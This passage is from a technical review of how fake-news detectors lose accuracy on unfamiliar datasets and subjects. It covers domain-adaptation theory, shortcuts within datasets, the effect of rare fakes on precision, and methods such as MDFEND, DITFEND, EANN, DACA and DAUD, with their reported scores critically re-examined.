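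Qwen3-32B did better than the transferred DeBERTa on seven of the ten datasets, including Celebrity and the COVID-19 posts. It did worse on ISOT and on the two datasets that count satire as real, Horne and Adali's articles and FakeVsSatire. Qwen's scores do not measure transfer in the same sense, because it had no source dataset to transfer from and may have been trained on some of the test items. On the COVID-19 posts, a DeBERTa trained on the right dataset still scored 97%, against Qwen's 83%.

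Differences of a few points in these results mean little. DeBERTa's in-domain score of 82% for Celebrity comes from a test set of only 100 articles, and its average over five training runs was 78%. The transfer scores are even less stable. When Dell'Oglio and colleagues removed the two datasets that contain satire, which made up 812 of about 71,000 articles, DeBERTa's accuracy on Celebrity fell from 65% to 56%, while its accuracy on Islamic issues rose from 44% to 57%.

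Some other leave-one-dataset-out scores in the preprint are wrong. Logistic regression and BERT have identical scores on all ten datasets. The supplement's recall figures match these scores for BERT but imply accuracies of only 50% to 59% for logistic regression. The rows for the support vector machine and for BiLSTM, a neural network that reads a text in both directions, are also identical. These rows are worth checking against the supplement or the journal version before quoting them. DeBERTa's scores match the supplement.

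Training on a small amount of data from the target dataset recovered much of the lost accuracy. Dell'Oglio and colleagues trained each method on 2,000 items, 100 real and 100 fake from each of the ten datasets, and tested it on the rest. DeBERTa was 83% accurate on Celebrity and 89% on the COVID-19 posts, compared with 65% and 60% when it was trained on more than 60,000 items from other datasets and none from the target.

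## Why accuracy falls: different words, different labelling rules and shortcuts in the data

A detector can fail on a new corpus because the texts are different, because fakes are rarer or more common, or because the people who labelled the corpus meant something else by "fake". It can also fail because it learned to recognise publishers or popular topics instead of signs that a story is false. Experiments that change one thing at a time suggest that unfamiliar publishers lower accuracy more than unfamiliar subjects do. Few experiments isolate the labelling rule, but simple arithmetic shows that a different rule can lower accuracy just as much.

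### Three things that can change

Let x be a text and y its label. Training data and target data can differ in three ways. The example here is a detector trained on LIAR's political statements and then used to rate the news stories in FakeHealth.

- The texts, P(x). Words such as "senator" and "tax" become rare, while "trial" and "dose" become common.
- The share of fakes, P(y). Fakes make up 44% of LIAR's training set after the usual split into two labels, but 28% of FakeHealth's news stories.
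- What counts as fake, P(y|x), which is the probability that a given text has the label "fake". An accurate but poorly reported story can be fake in FakeHealth, while someone who checked only its statements would call it real.

In *Lecture 2*, Tian (2024) calls a change in the texts "covariate shift" and a change in what counts as fake "posterior drift". The two changes can overlap. For example, if fakes become rarer, an ambiguous text is less likely to be fake even if the labelling rule stays the same.

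Researchers can measure a change in the texts by comparing unlabelled articles, but they need labelled articles or a description of the labelling rule to find out whether the meaning of "fake" has changed.

### An upper limit on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a classifier's error in a new domain:

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

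Their full version adds a margin for estimating d from a sample of texts, which shrinks as the sample grows.

The source error is the share of political statements that the detector gets wrong, say 15%.

The divergence, d, measures how much the two sets of texts differ for the kind of classifier in use. Any two classifiers of that kind disagree on some share of the political texts and some share of the health texts, and d is twice the largest possible gap between those shares. For instance, two detectors that differ only in the weight they give to "miracle" would agree on nearly all political statements, where the word is rare, but disagree on many health stories. Training on political statements gives no reason to prefer one detector over the other.

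The joint error, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier of that kind could achieve. If the best such classifier misclassifies 10% of political statements and 12% of health stories, λ is 0.22. With a source error of 0.15 and ½d of 0.10, the limit is 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.22 = 0.47, so the detector could misclassify up to 47% of health stories.

The proof compares the detector with this best compromise. On health stories, the detector's error is at most the compromise's error plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate is at most ½d higher than on political statements, where it is at most the sum of their errors, because the two can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these bounds gives the limit.

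Ben-David and colleagues also showed how to estimate a simpler form of the divergence without any truth labels. A researcher trains a classifier to tell political texts from health texts. If the best such classifier has an error rate of e on equal numbers of each, the divergence is 2(1 − 2e). Telling politics from health is easy, so e might be 5%, which gives a divergence of 1.8. For ordinary word-count classifiers, d is at least as large as this simpler measure, so ½d would be at least 0.9. Adding a source error of 15% takes the limit above 100%, so the theory guarantees nothing about the detector's accuracy, though the detector might still do well.

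LIAR shows that λ can be large even when the texts are identical and the divergence is therefore zero. Some researchers count "half true" statements as real and others count them as fake, which changes the labels of 2,114 of the 10,240 training statements. Any classifier must get each of these statements wrong under one of the two labelling rules, so its two error rates add up to at least 20.6%. A detector that reproduced one set of labels perfectly would be only 79% accurate on the other.

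No training method can remove this kind of error without target labels. Suppose one team labels a set of health stories by whether their statements are accurate, and another labels the same stories with FakeHealth's ten questions. A method that has only labelled political stories and unlabelled health stories receives the same input in both cases, so it produces the same detector. If the two rules label a story differently, that detector must be wrong about it under one of them. A more flexible classifier could in principle recognise health stories and apply a separate rule to them, which would make λ small, but the training method would need labelled health stories to learn that rule.

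The people who build misinformation datasets agree much less about what is fake than email users do about what is spam. Ben-David and colleagues expected labelling rules to differ little in practice. One of their examples was a spam filter moved from one group of email users to a new user, where they assumed that people would mostly agree.

### Rare fakes and false alarms

Many test sets are about half fake, but fakes are usually a much smaller part of what a detector would meet in use. If π is the share of fakes, r is the share of fakes the detector catches and f is the share of real items it wrongly flags, then

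precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

The table applies this to 10,000 articles. It assumes the detector is equally accurate on fake and real articles, with an accuracy of either 90% or 65%. The 65% figure is slightly better than DeBERTa's average of 60% on unfamiliar datasets.

| Share of fakes | Accuracy on each class | Fakes caught | Real articles flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
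| 5% | 90% | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| 50% | 65% | 3,250 | 1,750 | 65% |
| 5% | 65% | 325 | 3,325 | 9% |

When only 5% of articles are fake, even the better detector is wrong about two of every three articles it flags, and the weaker one is wrong about ten of every eleven. Overall accuracy doesn't show this, because it stays at 90% for the better detector and 65% for the weaker one whatever the share of fakes.

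In two large collections of American news, the share of fake articles is closer to the 5% case than to an even split. Bozarth and Budak (2020), in *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, counted 31,300 fake articles among 231,600 from the 2016 election (14%) and 37,400 among 304,100 from 2018 (12%). The paper gives 16% and 14%, which match the ratio of fake to real articles. With fake shares of 12% to 14%, a detector that was 90% accurate on each class would have a precision of 56% to 58%.

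A fall in the F1 score can therefore reflect a smaller share of fakes in the test set as well as a worse detector. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, separated the two effects using ISOT. Verma trained a word-count classifier on some of ISOT's subject categories, including Reuters political news, and tested it on others, including Reuters world news. Its F1 score was 0.81, compared with 0.99 on a random split. But fakes made up only 12% of the new test set, against 46% of the random one and, by Verma's figures, about 60% of the new training set. When Verma removed real articles from the new test set to bring the share of fakes back to 46%, F1 rose to 0.94, so the change in the share of fakes accounted for about three quarters of the fall.

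Verma puts the remaining loss at 5.2 points in average precision. That measure also falls when fakes become rarer, so the 4.8-point gap in F1 after the adjustment is a safer estimate.

DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, did much worse on the same test. It caught nearly all the fakes but also flagged about 77% of the real articles. Its F1 was 0.26, or 0.69 after the same adjustment. With a better cut-off between "real" and "fake", its unadjusted F1 would have been 0.80, so it still gave most fakes higher scores than most real articles. But choosing that cut-off requires labelled target data. The model had scored 0.9995 on held-out articles from its own training categories, so that score did not indicate how poorly it would transfer.

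### What forty words or a date can reveal

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label inside one corpus but is unrelated to truth. Thibault and colleagues looked for shortcuts with their 40-word random forest, which excluded words such as "the" and "of". They also tested a random forest given only the date of each item or, for tweets, the first three digits of the identifier, which reflect the date. Neither forty words nor a date is enough to judge whether a story is true, so a score well above the 50% expected from guessing suggests that the corpus contains a shortcut.

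| Dataset | Subject | Macro F1, 40 words | Macro F1, date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISOT | Politics | 92% | 88% |
| MM-COVID | Health | 77% | Not tested |
| Horne and Adali's articles | Politics | 72% | Not tested |
| TruthSeeker2023 | Politics | 67% | Not tested |
| Celebrity | Celebrities | 64% | Not tested |
| CoAID | Health | 61% | 48% |
| FakeCovid | Health | 50% | 50% |
| LIAR-New | Politics | 48% | 54% |
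| FakeNewsAMT | Six subjects | 46% | Not tested |
| Climate-FEVER | Environment | 45% | Not tested |
| LIAR | Politics | 40% | Not tested |

Thibault and colleagues flagged the first six datasets for containing words that predict the label, and passed the other five. In MM-COVID, all 134 items containing "clinic" are true, as are 142 of the 143 containing "India". In TruthSeeker2023, 10,620 of the 10,664 tweets that mention Biden are false, as are all 2,584 that mention Harris. A detector trained on these tweets could learn to treat any mention of Biden as a sign of falsehood, which would raise its accuracy on the test set but lower it almost anywhere else.

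Among the claim datasets, Twitter15 and Twitter16 had the highest scores for dates, at 86% and 96%. In ISOT, 2,926 fake articles fall outside the period the real ones cover, so their dates alone identify them as fake. Most datasets have no dates for individual items, so the test cannot show whether they share this problem.

A dataset can pass the word test and still contain shortcuts. FakeNewsAMT passed, even though readability measures alone are enough to distinguish most of its real texts from its fake ones. The test uses only forty common words, which are too few to reveal a difference in style.

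Removing obvious clues may not help much either. Verma found that ISOT's real and fake articles share no subject categories, so the category alone identifies every fake article. The name Reuters appears in 99% of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones, and about 19% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set. After Verma dealt with all three problems, a word-count classifier's F1 fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. Also deleting the 1,000 most informative words left it at 0.926. The clues included "said" and weekday names for real articles, and "video", "featured image" and "getty images" for fake ones. These reflect how a news agency and a website present their stories and are too widespread to filter out.

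Subject words can also be shortcuts. In *Improving Generalizability of Fake News Detection Methods using Propensity Score Matching*, researchers trained a logistic regression on each half of FakeNewsNet and tested it on the other. When they chose words by how many articles contained them, the top five for the PolitiFact half included "trump", "obama" and "senator", which help little in judging celebrity gossip.

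They then tried to separate each word's effect from that of the surrounding topic. For each word, they estimated how likely every article was to contain it and paired articles with similar probabilities, one with the word and one without. If the labels still differed within the pairs, the word itself was probably informative. This method favoured words such as "confirmed", "inside" and "nightmare". The chance that the classifier would score a random fake item above a random real one (50% is guessing) rose from 56% to 68% in one direction between politics and celebrity news, and from 63% to 67% in the other. Topic words therefore explain part of the loss in transfer, but most of the gap to a reliable detector remained.

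### Claims that the text alone cannot settle

Detectors are especially likely to rely on shortcuts when the text doesn't contain enough information to judge the claim. Thibault and colleagues had eight experts sort 1,230 claims into three groups.

- Possible to judge as written, such as "Bill Clinton death ruled a homicide, death by poison".
- Possible with a web search, such as a claim that a law lets people in Spain go running during a state of alarm.
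- Impossible even with a search, such as a claim that COVID-19 cases are going up because testing is going up, with no place or date.

All eight experts, and a language model that did the same task, put at least half of the claims in the second and third groups. Pairs of experts agreed on 77% of the claims they both labelled, so the exact proportion is uncertain.

This limits how accurate a detector without access to evidence can be by judging content. If half the claims in a balanced dataset are impossible to judge from the text, a detector that guessed on those and got the rest right would be 75% accurate. To score higher, it would have to use memorised facts, shortcuts or the general plausibility of a claim. Plausibility is a legitimate clue, since an outlandish claim is more likely to be false, but RoBERTa's results on LIAR-New's impossible statements suggest that shortcuts probably play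 a part too.

Missing context also makes some datasets harder than others. When Thibault and colleagues gave GPT-4o a web search tool, it tended to score higher on datasets with more checkable claims (correlation of 0.56). Within a dataset, though, a claim's checkability hardly predicted whether GPT-4o got it right.

### From publisher labels to checked articles

Source-level labels also change what counts as fake. In *The Data Challenge in Misinformation Detection*, Torabi Asr and Taboada (2018) tested whether a detector trained on such labels could recognise false articles that people had checked individually.

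A word-count classifier learned four labels from about 20,000 articles that Hannah Rashkin and colleagues had collected from eight sources: "trusted" for articles from established news agencies and newspapers, "satire" for three humour publications such as The Onion, and "hoax" and "propaganda" for two websites each. Its F1 score was 0.96 on the development set but 0.75 on the test set, which came from different websites. The labelling method was the same for both sets, so it does not explain this drop.

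They then applied the classifier to three sets of individually checked articles.

| Test set | Articles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Satirical and genuine news on matched topics | 360 | The two kinds received similar mixes of labels |
| BuzzFeed's checks of 2016 election stories | 1,380 | "Hoax" was the most common verdict for every rating, including "mostly true" |
| Stories checked by Snopes, on many topics | 145 | False stories more often received "hoax" or "propaganda" |

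In each set, the classifier's verdicts were related to the true ratings, but too weakly to be useful for most articles. Torabi Asr and Taboada concluded that the classifier relied heavily on topic, since it did worst where real and fake articles covered the same topics. The satire test is good evidence for this because its articles were deliberately matched by topic.

Publisher style could also explain the BuzzFeed result. Six of the nine Facebook pages behind that set were strongly partisan, and their accurate articles may have read like articles from hoax websites. A classifier that recognised publishers by their style would then have labelled them hoaxes too. The Snopes set is small, and the first two annotators disagreed about half of the 312 articles it was drawn from, mostly over whether an article was the source of the claim Snopes had checked. A third annotator settled these cases.

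### Short claims and long articles

Verma tested three detectors trained on ISOT, whose articles average 415 words, on LIAR's test statements, which average 18. All three were less accurate than always answering "real", which would be right 56% of the time. Every statement contained at least one term that the word-count classifiers had learned, so a complete lack of familiar words doesn't explain the failure. But short statements have no headlines, attributions or image credits, which were among the clues that worked on ISOT. ISOT also labels articles by publisher, whereas LIAR labels each statement individually. Verma acknowledges that this test cannot separate the effects of source and text length.

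Length can also be a shortcut within a corpus. In Ax-to-Grind, a collection of Urdu news, fake items average 117 words and real ones 35. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, trained a multilingual relative of BERT on Ax-to-Grind and tested the model on another Urdu collection, Notri-Fact, where fake and real items both average 160 to 170 words. The model labelled 99.7% of Notri-Fact items fake, although only half were. A model trained on Notri-Fact did much better on Ax-to-Grind, with a macro F1 of 0.77.

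Haroon reports a macro F1 of 0.005 for the failed test, but a detector that labels almost everything fake in a balanced collection would score about 0.33. The 0.005 is consistent with the F1 for the "real" class alone. Length could plausibly explain the failure, but other detectors have also labelled nearly everything fake on new corpora, including some whose training data had no such large gap in length.

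Detectors can fail even when the type of text stays the same. In Hoy and Koulouri's tests, detectors trained on ISOT did badly on other collections of full articles about the same election. Dell'Oglio and colleagues found only small differences between moving a detector to a similar type of text and moving it to a different one. They note that their datasets also differ in topic, source, date and labelling rule, and that their experiments cannot isolate the effect of any one of these.

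### New subjects or new publishers?

*Capturing the Style of Fake News* (Przybyła, 2020) separates subject from publisher most clearly. Przybyła collected 103,219 pages from 205 unreliable websites and 18 trusted ones, and a program sorted them into 100 topics by vocabulary. He tested four detectors on randomly selected pages, on topics absent from the training data, and on websites absent from it. The style-based detector used features such as sentence length, grammatical patterns and categories of emotional words, and the sentence-based network averaged its predictions over all the sentences on a page.

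| Detector | Random pages | Unseen topics | Unseen websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.8% | 99.7% | 79.6% |
| Word counts | 99.1% | 98.9% | 70.8% |
| Style features | 92.7% | 91.7% | 81.0% |
| Sentence-based network | 89.9% | 89.2% | 82.5% |

Each detector's accuracy fell by no more than about one percentage point on new topics, but by between 7 and 28 points on new websites. BERT and the word-count classifier were the most accurate on a random split of pages but less accurate than the other two on unseen websites. Someone choosing a detector by its score on the random split would have picked one that relied more on recognising publishers.

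Bozarth and Budak found a similar effect even after removing the names of news sites from the articles. A detector based on words and word pairs had a 97% chance of scoring a random fake article above a random real one when it had trained on articles from the same websites, but only a 72% chance when the websites were new. House style may be one reason. The New York Times, for example, calls the president "Mr." A detector that used only style and psychological word categories dropped less on the election articles, from 80% to 73%. The detectors also wrongly flagged articles from trusted conservative sites more often than those from trusted liberal ones.

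Time had less effect in some of these tests. Verma's word-count classifier did just as well on ISOT's later articles as on a random selection when both had the same share of fakes. But the articles cover a short period in which Reuters kept the same style. Two of Bozarth and Budak's text-based detectors did worse on later articles.

Przybyła's results are weak evidence that subject hardly matters, because each article took its website's label and the unseen-topic test used websites the detector had already seen in training. A detector could therefore succeed by recognising the publisher, whatever the topic. FakeNewsAMT has a similar weakness, since its two groups of writers stay the same when the subject changes. Subject did affect the errors in Bozarth and Budak's tests, where text-based detectors wrongly flagged trustworthy articles about scandals more often than those about policy or the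 election.

A better test would use true and false articles from the same publishers, on several subjects, with each article checked individually. Verma suggests building such a corpus from articles that an outlet later corrected or retracted. FakeHealth is the closest existing example, because its real and fake stories mostly come from the same news organisations. With few publisher clues, a word-count classifier did worse on its news stories than always answering "real". However, FakeHealth's labels measure the quality of the reporting more than whether it is true.

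## Training methods that carry a detector from one subject to another

Special training methods make detectors somewhat better on unfamiliar subjects, but 100 to 200 labelled items from the new subject usually help more. The methods differ mainly in the data they require. Some need labelled articles on every subject, others need only unlabelled articles on the new subject, and some recent ones also use records of who shared each story.

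### Training on several subjects at once

*MDFEND* (Nan, Cao and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset covering many subjects and a detector designed for it. The dataset, Weibo21, has 9,128 posts from the Chinese social network Weibo, dated December 2014 to March 2021. Weibo's moderators had ruled that 4,488 of them were misinformation. The other 4,640 were real news verified by NewsVerify, a service that looks for suspicious posts and checks them. The real posts therefore probably looked doubtful too, which makes them a better comparison than articles from a trusted news agency.

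Ten people sorted the posts into nine subjects and discussed any post that fewer than nine of them agreed on. The subjects differ in size and in their share of fake posts, which is 76% for disasters and 27% for finance.

The detector, MDFEND, classifies a post in five steps.

1. BERT turns each word into a vector (a list of numbers), and a small network combines these into one vector for the whole post.
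2. The program looks up a vector for the post's subject, which it has learned during training.
3. Several small networks, called experts, each produce their own vector for the post.
4. A gate uses the vectors from steps 1 and 2 to give each expert a weight. The weights add up to 1.
5. The program adds up the experts' vectors, each multiplied by its weight, and a classifier turns the result into a probability that the post is fake.

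For example, the gate might give three experts weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for a health post but 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for a finance post. Health posts then have the most influence on the first expert's training, and finance posts on the third's. This division develops as training reduces the error in predicting the labels, without anyone assigning experts to subjects.

The table compares MDFEND's F1 scores with those of two simpler detectors, each trained either on one subject at a time or on all nine together. TextCNN is a small network that detects short patterns of words, and MDFEND's experts have the same design.

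| Subject | Posts | TextCNN, one subject | TextCNN, all subjects | BERT, one subject | BERT, all subjects | MDFEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 236 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Military | 343 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Education | 491 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Disasters | 776 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Politics | 852 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
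| Health | 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Finance | 1,321 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Entertainment | 1,440 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Society | 2,669 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Average | | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Nan and colleagues concluded that training on all subjects generally works much better than training on one. For TextCNN, that conclusion depends on comparing two scores calculated in different ways. They averaged the scores for the nine subjects to get 0.838 for single-subject training, but calculated the 0.869 for combined training from all the test posts together. The average over subjects for combined training is 0.840, so TextCNN gained almost nothing. It improved on military and finance posts and got worse on the other seven subjects.

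BERT gained from combined training, but it scored lower than it could have because the team did not fine-tune it. MDFEND would probably have a smaller lead over a fine-tuned BERT.

MDFEND also requires a subject label for each post, and it has no vector for a subject that was missing from its training data. *FuDFEND* (2022) relaxes the labelling requirement by giving the gate a "fuzzy" subject label, so a story about an actor's vaccination can count as partly health and partly entertainment. *Toward Effective Multi-Domain Rumor Detection in Social Networks* (Sheikhqoraei, Heshmati and colleagues, 2026) used a similar gate on about 8,000 Persian posts on seven subjects and reported an F1 score of 80%. The labels in that dataset separate rumours from other posts, but some of the rumours are true, so the score does not measure how well the detector recognises misinformation.

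### The seesaw problem

TextCNN's results show what researchers call the seesaw problem, in which training a detector on several subjects improves it on some and makes it worse on others. *Improving Fake News Detection of Influential Domain via Domain- and Instance-Level Transfer* (Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem by concentrating on one target subject at a time. Its method, DITFEND, works with many kinds of detector and has three stages.

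The first stage uses meta-learning, which looks for a starting point from which a detector can adapt quickly to any of the subjects. For each subject d, the program takes a trial training step on one batch of articles:

θ_d = θ − α∇L_d(θ),

where θ stands for the detector's internal numbers, L_d is its error on the batch, and α is the size of the step. It then measures the error of the adjusted detector on a second batch from the same subject. After doing this for several subjects, it changes the original θ so as to reduce the sum of these second errors.

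The second stage weights articles on other subjects to select which ones to keep. A language model is trained to fill in hidden words in articles on the target subject, then fills in hidden words in each article on the other subjects. The article's weight is 1 divided by the model's perplexity, which equals the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the correct words. If those probabilities are mostly around 0.25, the weight is about 0.25. With health as the target, a political story about how deadly COVID-19 is should get a higher weight than one about immigration.

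In the third stage, the detector from the first stage trains on the target articles at full weight and on the others at their reduced weights.

Nan and colleagues added DITFEND to eight detectors and tested each on four target subjects. Macro F1 rose in 28 of the 32 comparisons. With COVID-19 as the target, RoBERTa's score rose from 0.901 to 0.936 and MDFEND's from 0.933 to 0.949. Three of the four declines were for MMOE, another detector with several experts, whose score on Chinese political news fell from 0.878 to 0.852.

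The weighted articles from other subjects contributed little to DITFEND's performance on political posts in Weibo21. DITFEND raised RoBERTa's macro F1 on these posts from 0.837 to 0.878, and leaving the weighted articles out of the third stage lowered the score only to 0.869. Replacing meta-learning with ordinary training lowered it more, from 0.878 to 0.856.

The team also ran a more realistic test on a month of posts from late 2021, with earlier posts as training data and about 40 real posts for every fake one. DITFEND improved two detectors' ability to rank fake posts above real ones by 1.4% and 2.9%. The team reports only these relative gains, not the underlying scores, so we can't tell how many false alarms a user would get.

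DITFEND avoids the seesaw by producing a separate detector for each target, so covering nine subjects would mean running the last two stages nine times. It also requires labelled articles on the target. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026), which covers news with images, does not need truth labels for the target and tries to reduce the average error across subjects, counting each subject equally. In Weibo21, science would then count as much as society, which has 11 times as many posts.

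### Making features uninformative about the subject

Another approach is to remove the information that identifies a subject. The best-known example is EANN (Event Adversarial Neural Network), which Wang, Ma and colleagues introduced in 2018 for posts with text and images. They designed it to ignore details specific to one news event, and later researchers adapted it to ignore the subject.

EANN has a shared network that turns each article into a set of features, and two classifiers that use them. One predicts whether the article is fake and the other predicts its subject. Training adjusts each classifier to reduce its own errors, but it adjusts the shared network to reduce

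L_label − c · L_subject,

where L_label and L_subject are the errors of the two classifiers and c sets the balance between them. Because of the minus sign, the shared network improves when the subject classifier gets worse. If the word "senator" makes political articles easy to recognise, training pushes the network to stop passing on that information. This kind of training is called adversarial because the two parts have opposite goals.

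If the method works, articles on different subjects have similar features, which reduces the divergence term in Ben-David and colleagues' error bound. The method does not address differences in what counts as fake.

Adversarial training can also remove useful information. In Weibo21, most disaster posts are fake and most finance posts are real, so a feature that perfectly separated fake from real would also help tell disaster posts from finance posts. The subject classifier could use that feature, so training would push the shared network to weaken it.

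A text-only version of EANN had an average F1 of 0.88 over the nine subjects in Weibo21, compared with 0.84 for TextCNN, whose design is otherwise similar. But all nine subjects were in the training data. *Cross-Domain Fake News Detection on Unseen Domains* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of only 0.52 to 0.58 for EANN on subjects it had not been trained on. Features that don't reveal which training subject an article is about may still be of little use on a new subject.

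### The case for keeping what is specific to a subject

Silva, Luo and colleagues (2021) argued in *Embracing Domain Differences in Fake News* that a detector should keep both subject-specific knowledge and knowledge shared across subjects. A phrase that is suspicious in a health story may be normal in celebrity gossip, and a detector needs information about the subject to treat the two differently.

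Their method does not need subject labels. It builds a network that links the words in each headline with the Twitter users who shared the story, and an algorithm finds closely connected groups in it. Each story gets a score for how strongly it belongs to each group, so it can belong to several. The detector then produces two sets of features, one specific to the subject and one shared, and training reduces

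L = L_label + a · L_rebuild + b · L_specific − c · L_shared.

L_rebuild is the error in reconstructing the original input from both sets of features, so minimizing it helps preserve information. L_specific and L_shared are the errors in predicting the group scores from the specific and shared features, respectively. The specific features are trained to make the group scores easy to predict, while the shared features are trained adversarially, as in EANN, to make them hard to predict.

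The method did better than EANN on each of three datasets used together for training.

| Method | PolitiFact half of FakeNewsNet | GossipCop half of FakeNewsNet | CoAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| EANN | 0.798 | 0.813 | 0.808 |
| Silva and colleagues' full method | 0.835 | 0.836 | 0.869 |
| Without the subject-specific loss | 0.786 | 0.828 | 0.853 |
| Without the shared loss | 0.815 | 0.829 | 0.858 |

The last two rows are better evidence for the argument than the comparison with EANN, which differs from the full method in other ways. Removing the subject-specific loss lowered F1 by five points on political news but by less than two on the other datasets. The CoAID scores are uncertain because the version used here had only 135 fake items and a quarter of the data was used for testing.

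Silva and colleagues found that the method's performance dropped substantially on subjects that were rare or missing in training, so these results don't mean that it works on new subjects. To reduce the problem, they chose more carefully which stories to label. They used the group scores to sort unlabelled stories into bins of similar ones, picked one at random from each bin, and repeated the process with new bins until they had enough. When they labelled 10% of the available stories, or about 445, this raised F1 by 24% on PolitiFact and 27% on CoAID compared with choosing stories at random. Random choice had selected mostly celebrity stories because these were the most numerous.

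### Adapting to a new subject with few or no labels

At the start of an epidemic, thousands of articles about the disease may appear before any have been fact-checked. In *Early Detection of Misinformation for Infodemic Management*, Mao, Zhao and Fang (2024) simulated this by giving a detector labelled political and entertainment news from FakeNewsNet and 6,067 COVID-19 articles from MM-COVID with their labels hidden.

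Their method, DACA, combines four kinds of training.

1. A classifier learns to tell real from fake using the political and entertainment articles.
2. Adversarial training makes the features of those articles similar to the features of the COVID-19 articles.
3. A separate network learns to measure how similar two articles are. For each labelled article, training raises its similarity to one article with the same label and lowers its similarity to three with the opposite label. This is called contrastive learning.
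4. For each labelled article, the program finds the most similar and least similar COVID-19 articles. Training brings the classifier's verdicts on the labelled article and its closest match together, and pushes its verdicts on the labelled article and its most distant match apart.

The loss in the third step is

−ln [e^(s/τ) / (e^(s/τ) + e^(n₁/τ) + e^(n₂/τ) + e^(n₃/τ))],

where s is the similarity to the article with the same label, n₁ to n₃ are the similarities to the other three, and τ is 0.5. If s is 0.8 and the others are all 0.2, the loss is 0.64. Moving the others to −0.6 reduces it to 0.17.

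Mao and colleagues present the fourth step as a way to handle differences in what counts as fake, which earlier methods ignored. But they have no COVID-19 labels, so they use the classifier's predictions instead. The step therefore assumes that similar articles should have the same label. If the fact-checkers who labelled the COVID-19 articles had used a different rule, the step would still apply the old rule to the new subject.

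The table compares DACA's F1 scores with those of three other methods as the number of labelled COVID-19 articles increases. DANN uses adversarial training. MK-MMD and CANMD, a contrastive adaptation network from 2022, measure the gap between the two sets of features directly and train the detector to reduce it.

| Labelled COVID-19 articles | DACA | CANMD | DANN | MK-MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.719 | 0.661 | 0.650 | 0.687 |
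| 50 | 0.838 | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.795 |
| 100 | 0.883 | 0.844 | 0.857 | 0.843 |
| 150 | 0.904 | 0.865 | 0.884 | 0.863 |

These are probably macro F1 scores. The paper defines F1 only for the fake class, but some of its F1 scores are lower than both precision and recall, which is hard to explain unless the scores are averages over the two classes.

DACA was the best method in every row, but labels made more difference than the choice of method. The first 50 labels raised the four scores in the table by 10.8 to 15.3 points, while without labels DACA led the other three methods by 3.2 to 6.9 points. DANN with 50 labels did much better than DACA with none. DACA's F1 advantage over MK-MMD disappeared once a quarter of the COVID-19 articles had labels.

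When Mao and colleagues removed the third and fourth steps, the score without labels fell from 0.719 to 0.650. Removing only the third step gave a score of 0.648, so matching articles helped only when the program had learned a suitable measure of similarity.

### Using what readers do

Some people share news on several subjects, and their behaviour on one may help a detector on another. For example, a health story might deserve suspicion if someone who shares it has often shared false political stories. *A Macro- and Micro-Hierarchical Transfer Learning Framework for Cross-Domain Fake News Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in MMHT, which learns from readers active in both politics and entertainment. MMHT is also designed to discard features common to both subjects but unrelated to truth, such as starting an article with background before the main event.

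DAUD, which Yang, Ding and colleagues introduced in February 2026, uses a large language model to summarise each article's style, sentiment, structure, logical consistency and source credibility. The model also writes a profile of each Twitter user, including what kind of news the user likes and whether the account seems to belong to an ordinary user, a debunker or a malicious user. It then predicts which past stories the user reposted, and revises the profile when its predictions are wrong. Finally, it predicts which other stories the user would share and writes comments in the user's style. A second part of DAUD combines this output with the original articles and posts, and tries to keep only the features that work across subjects.

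Yang and colleagues trained each method on two of three subjects and tested it on the third. The last column of the table shows DAUD's F1 when its training data also included the target subject.

| Target subject | EANN | REAL-FND | MMHT | DAUD | DAUD with target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 52% | 76% | 74% | 78% | 96% |
| Entertainment | 58% | 67% | 72% | 73% | 89% |
| COVID-19 | 55% | 69% | 71% | 73% | 92% |

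DAUD scored about two points higher than the best earlier method on each subject, but still 16 to 19 points below its own scores with target data. Removing the language model's contributions lowered performance by 4% to 7%, and removing the part that combines features lowered it by 9% to 10%.

The labelled news used to train parts of DAUD did not cover these subjects, but the training data for its language model may have included these old stories and their fact-checks. The method also depends on readers who are active on more than one subject, and Yang and colleagues leave the case without such readers to future work. Many datasets, including Celebrity, FakeNewsAMT and Climate-FEVER, have no information about readers, and X's limits on access make it harder to collect. A detector that relies on shares also cannot classify a story until people have shared it.

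### MERMAID and the need for data

The people who designed the methods ran most of these tests, and the English tests largely share the same data, the two halves of FakeNewsNet and a COVID-19 dataset. Dell'Oglio and colleagues, who did not develop the MERMAID design, tested it more broadly. Like MDFEND, MERMAID has several experts and a gate, but its gate chooses experts by an article's content instead of a subject label, so it can handle articles from a dataset it was not trained on.

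When MERMAID was trained on nine whole datasets and tested on the tenth, it did best among the fully trained methods on six of the ten, including one tie. Its average accuracy was 63%, compared with 60% for DeBERTa. It did much better than DeBERTa on the Notre-Dame fire dataset (66% against 47%) and PolitiFact (81% against 67%), but worse on the COVID-19 posts (48% against 60%). On three datasets, including the COVID-19 posts, it was less accurate than always choosing the more common label.

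With less training data, MERMAID fell well behind DeBERTa. When Dell'Oglio and colleagues used only 100 real and 100 fake items from each dataset, DeBERTa averaged 81% accuracy and MERMAID 66%. On items about Islamic issues, MERMAID was right only 25% of the time, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

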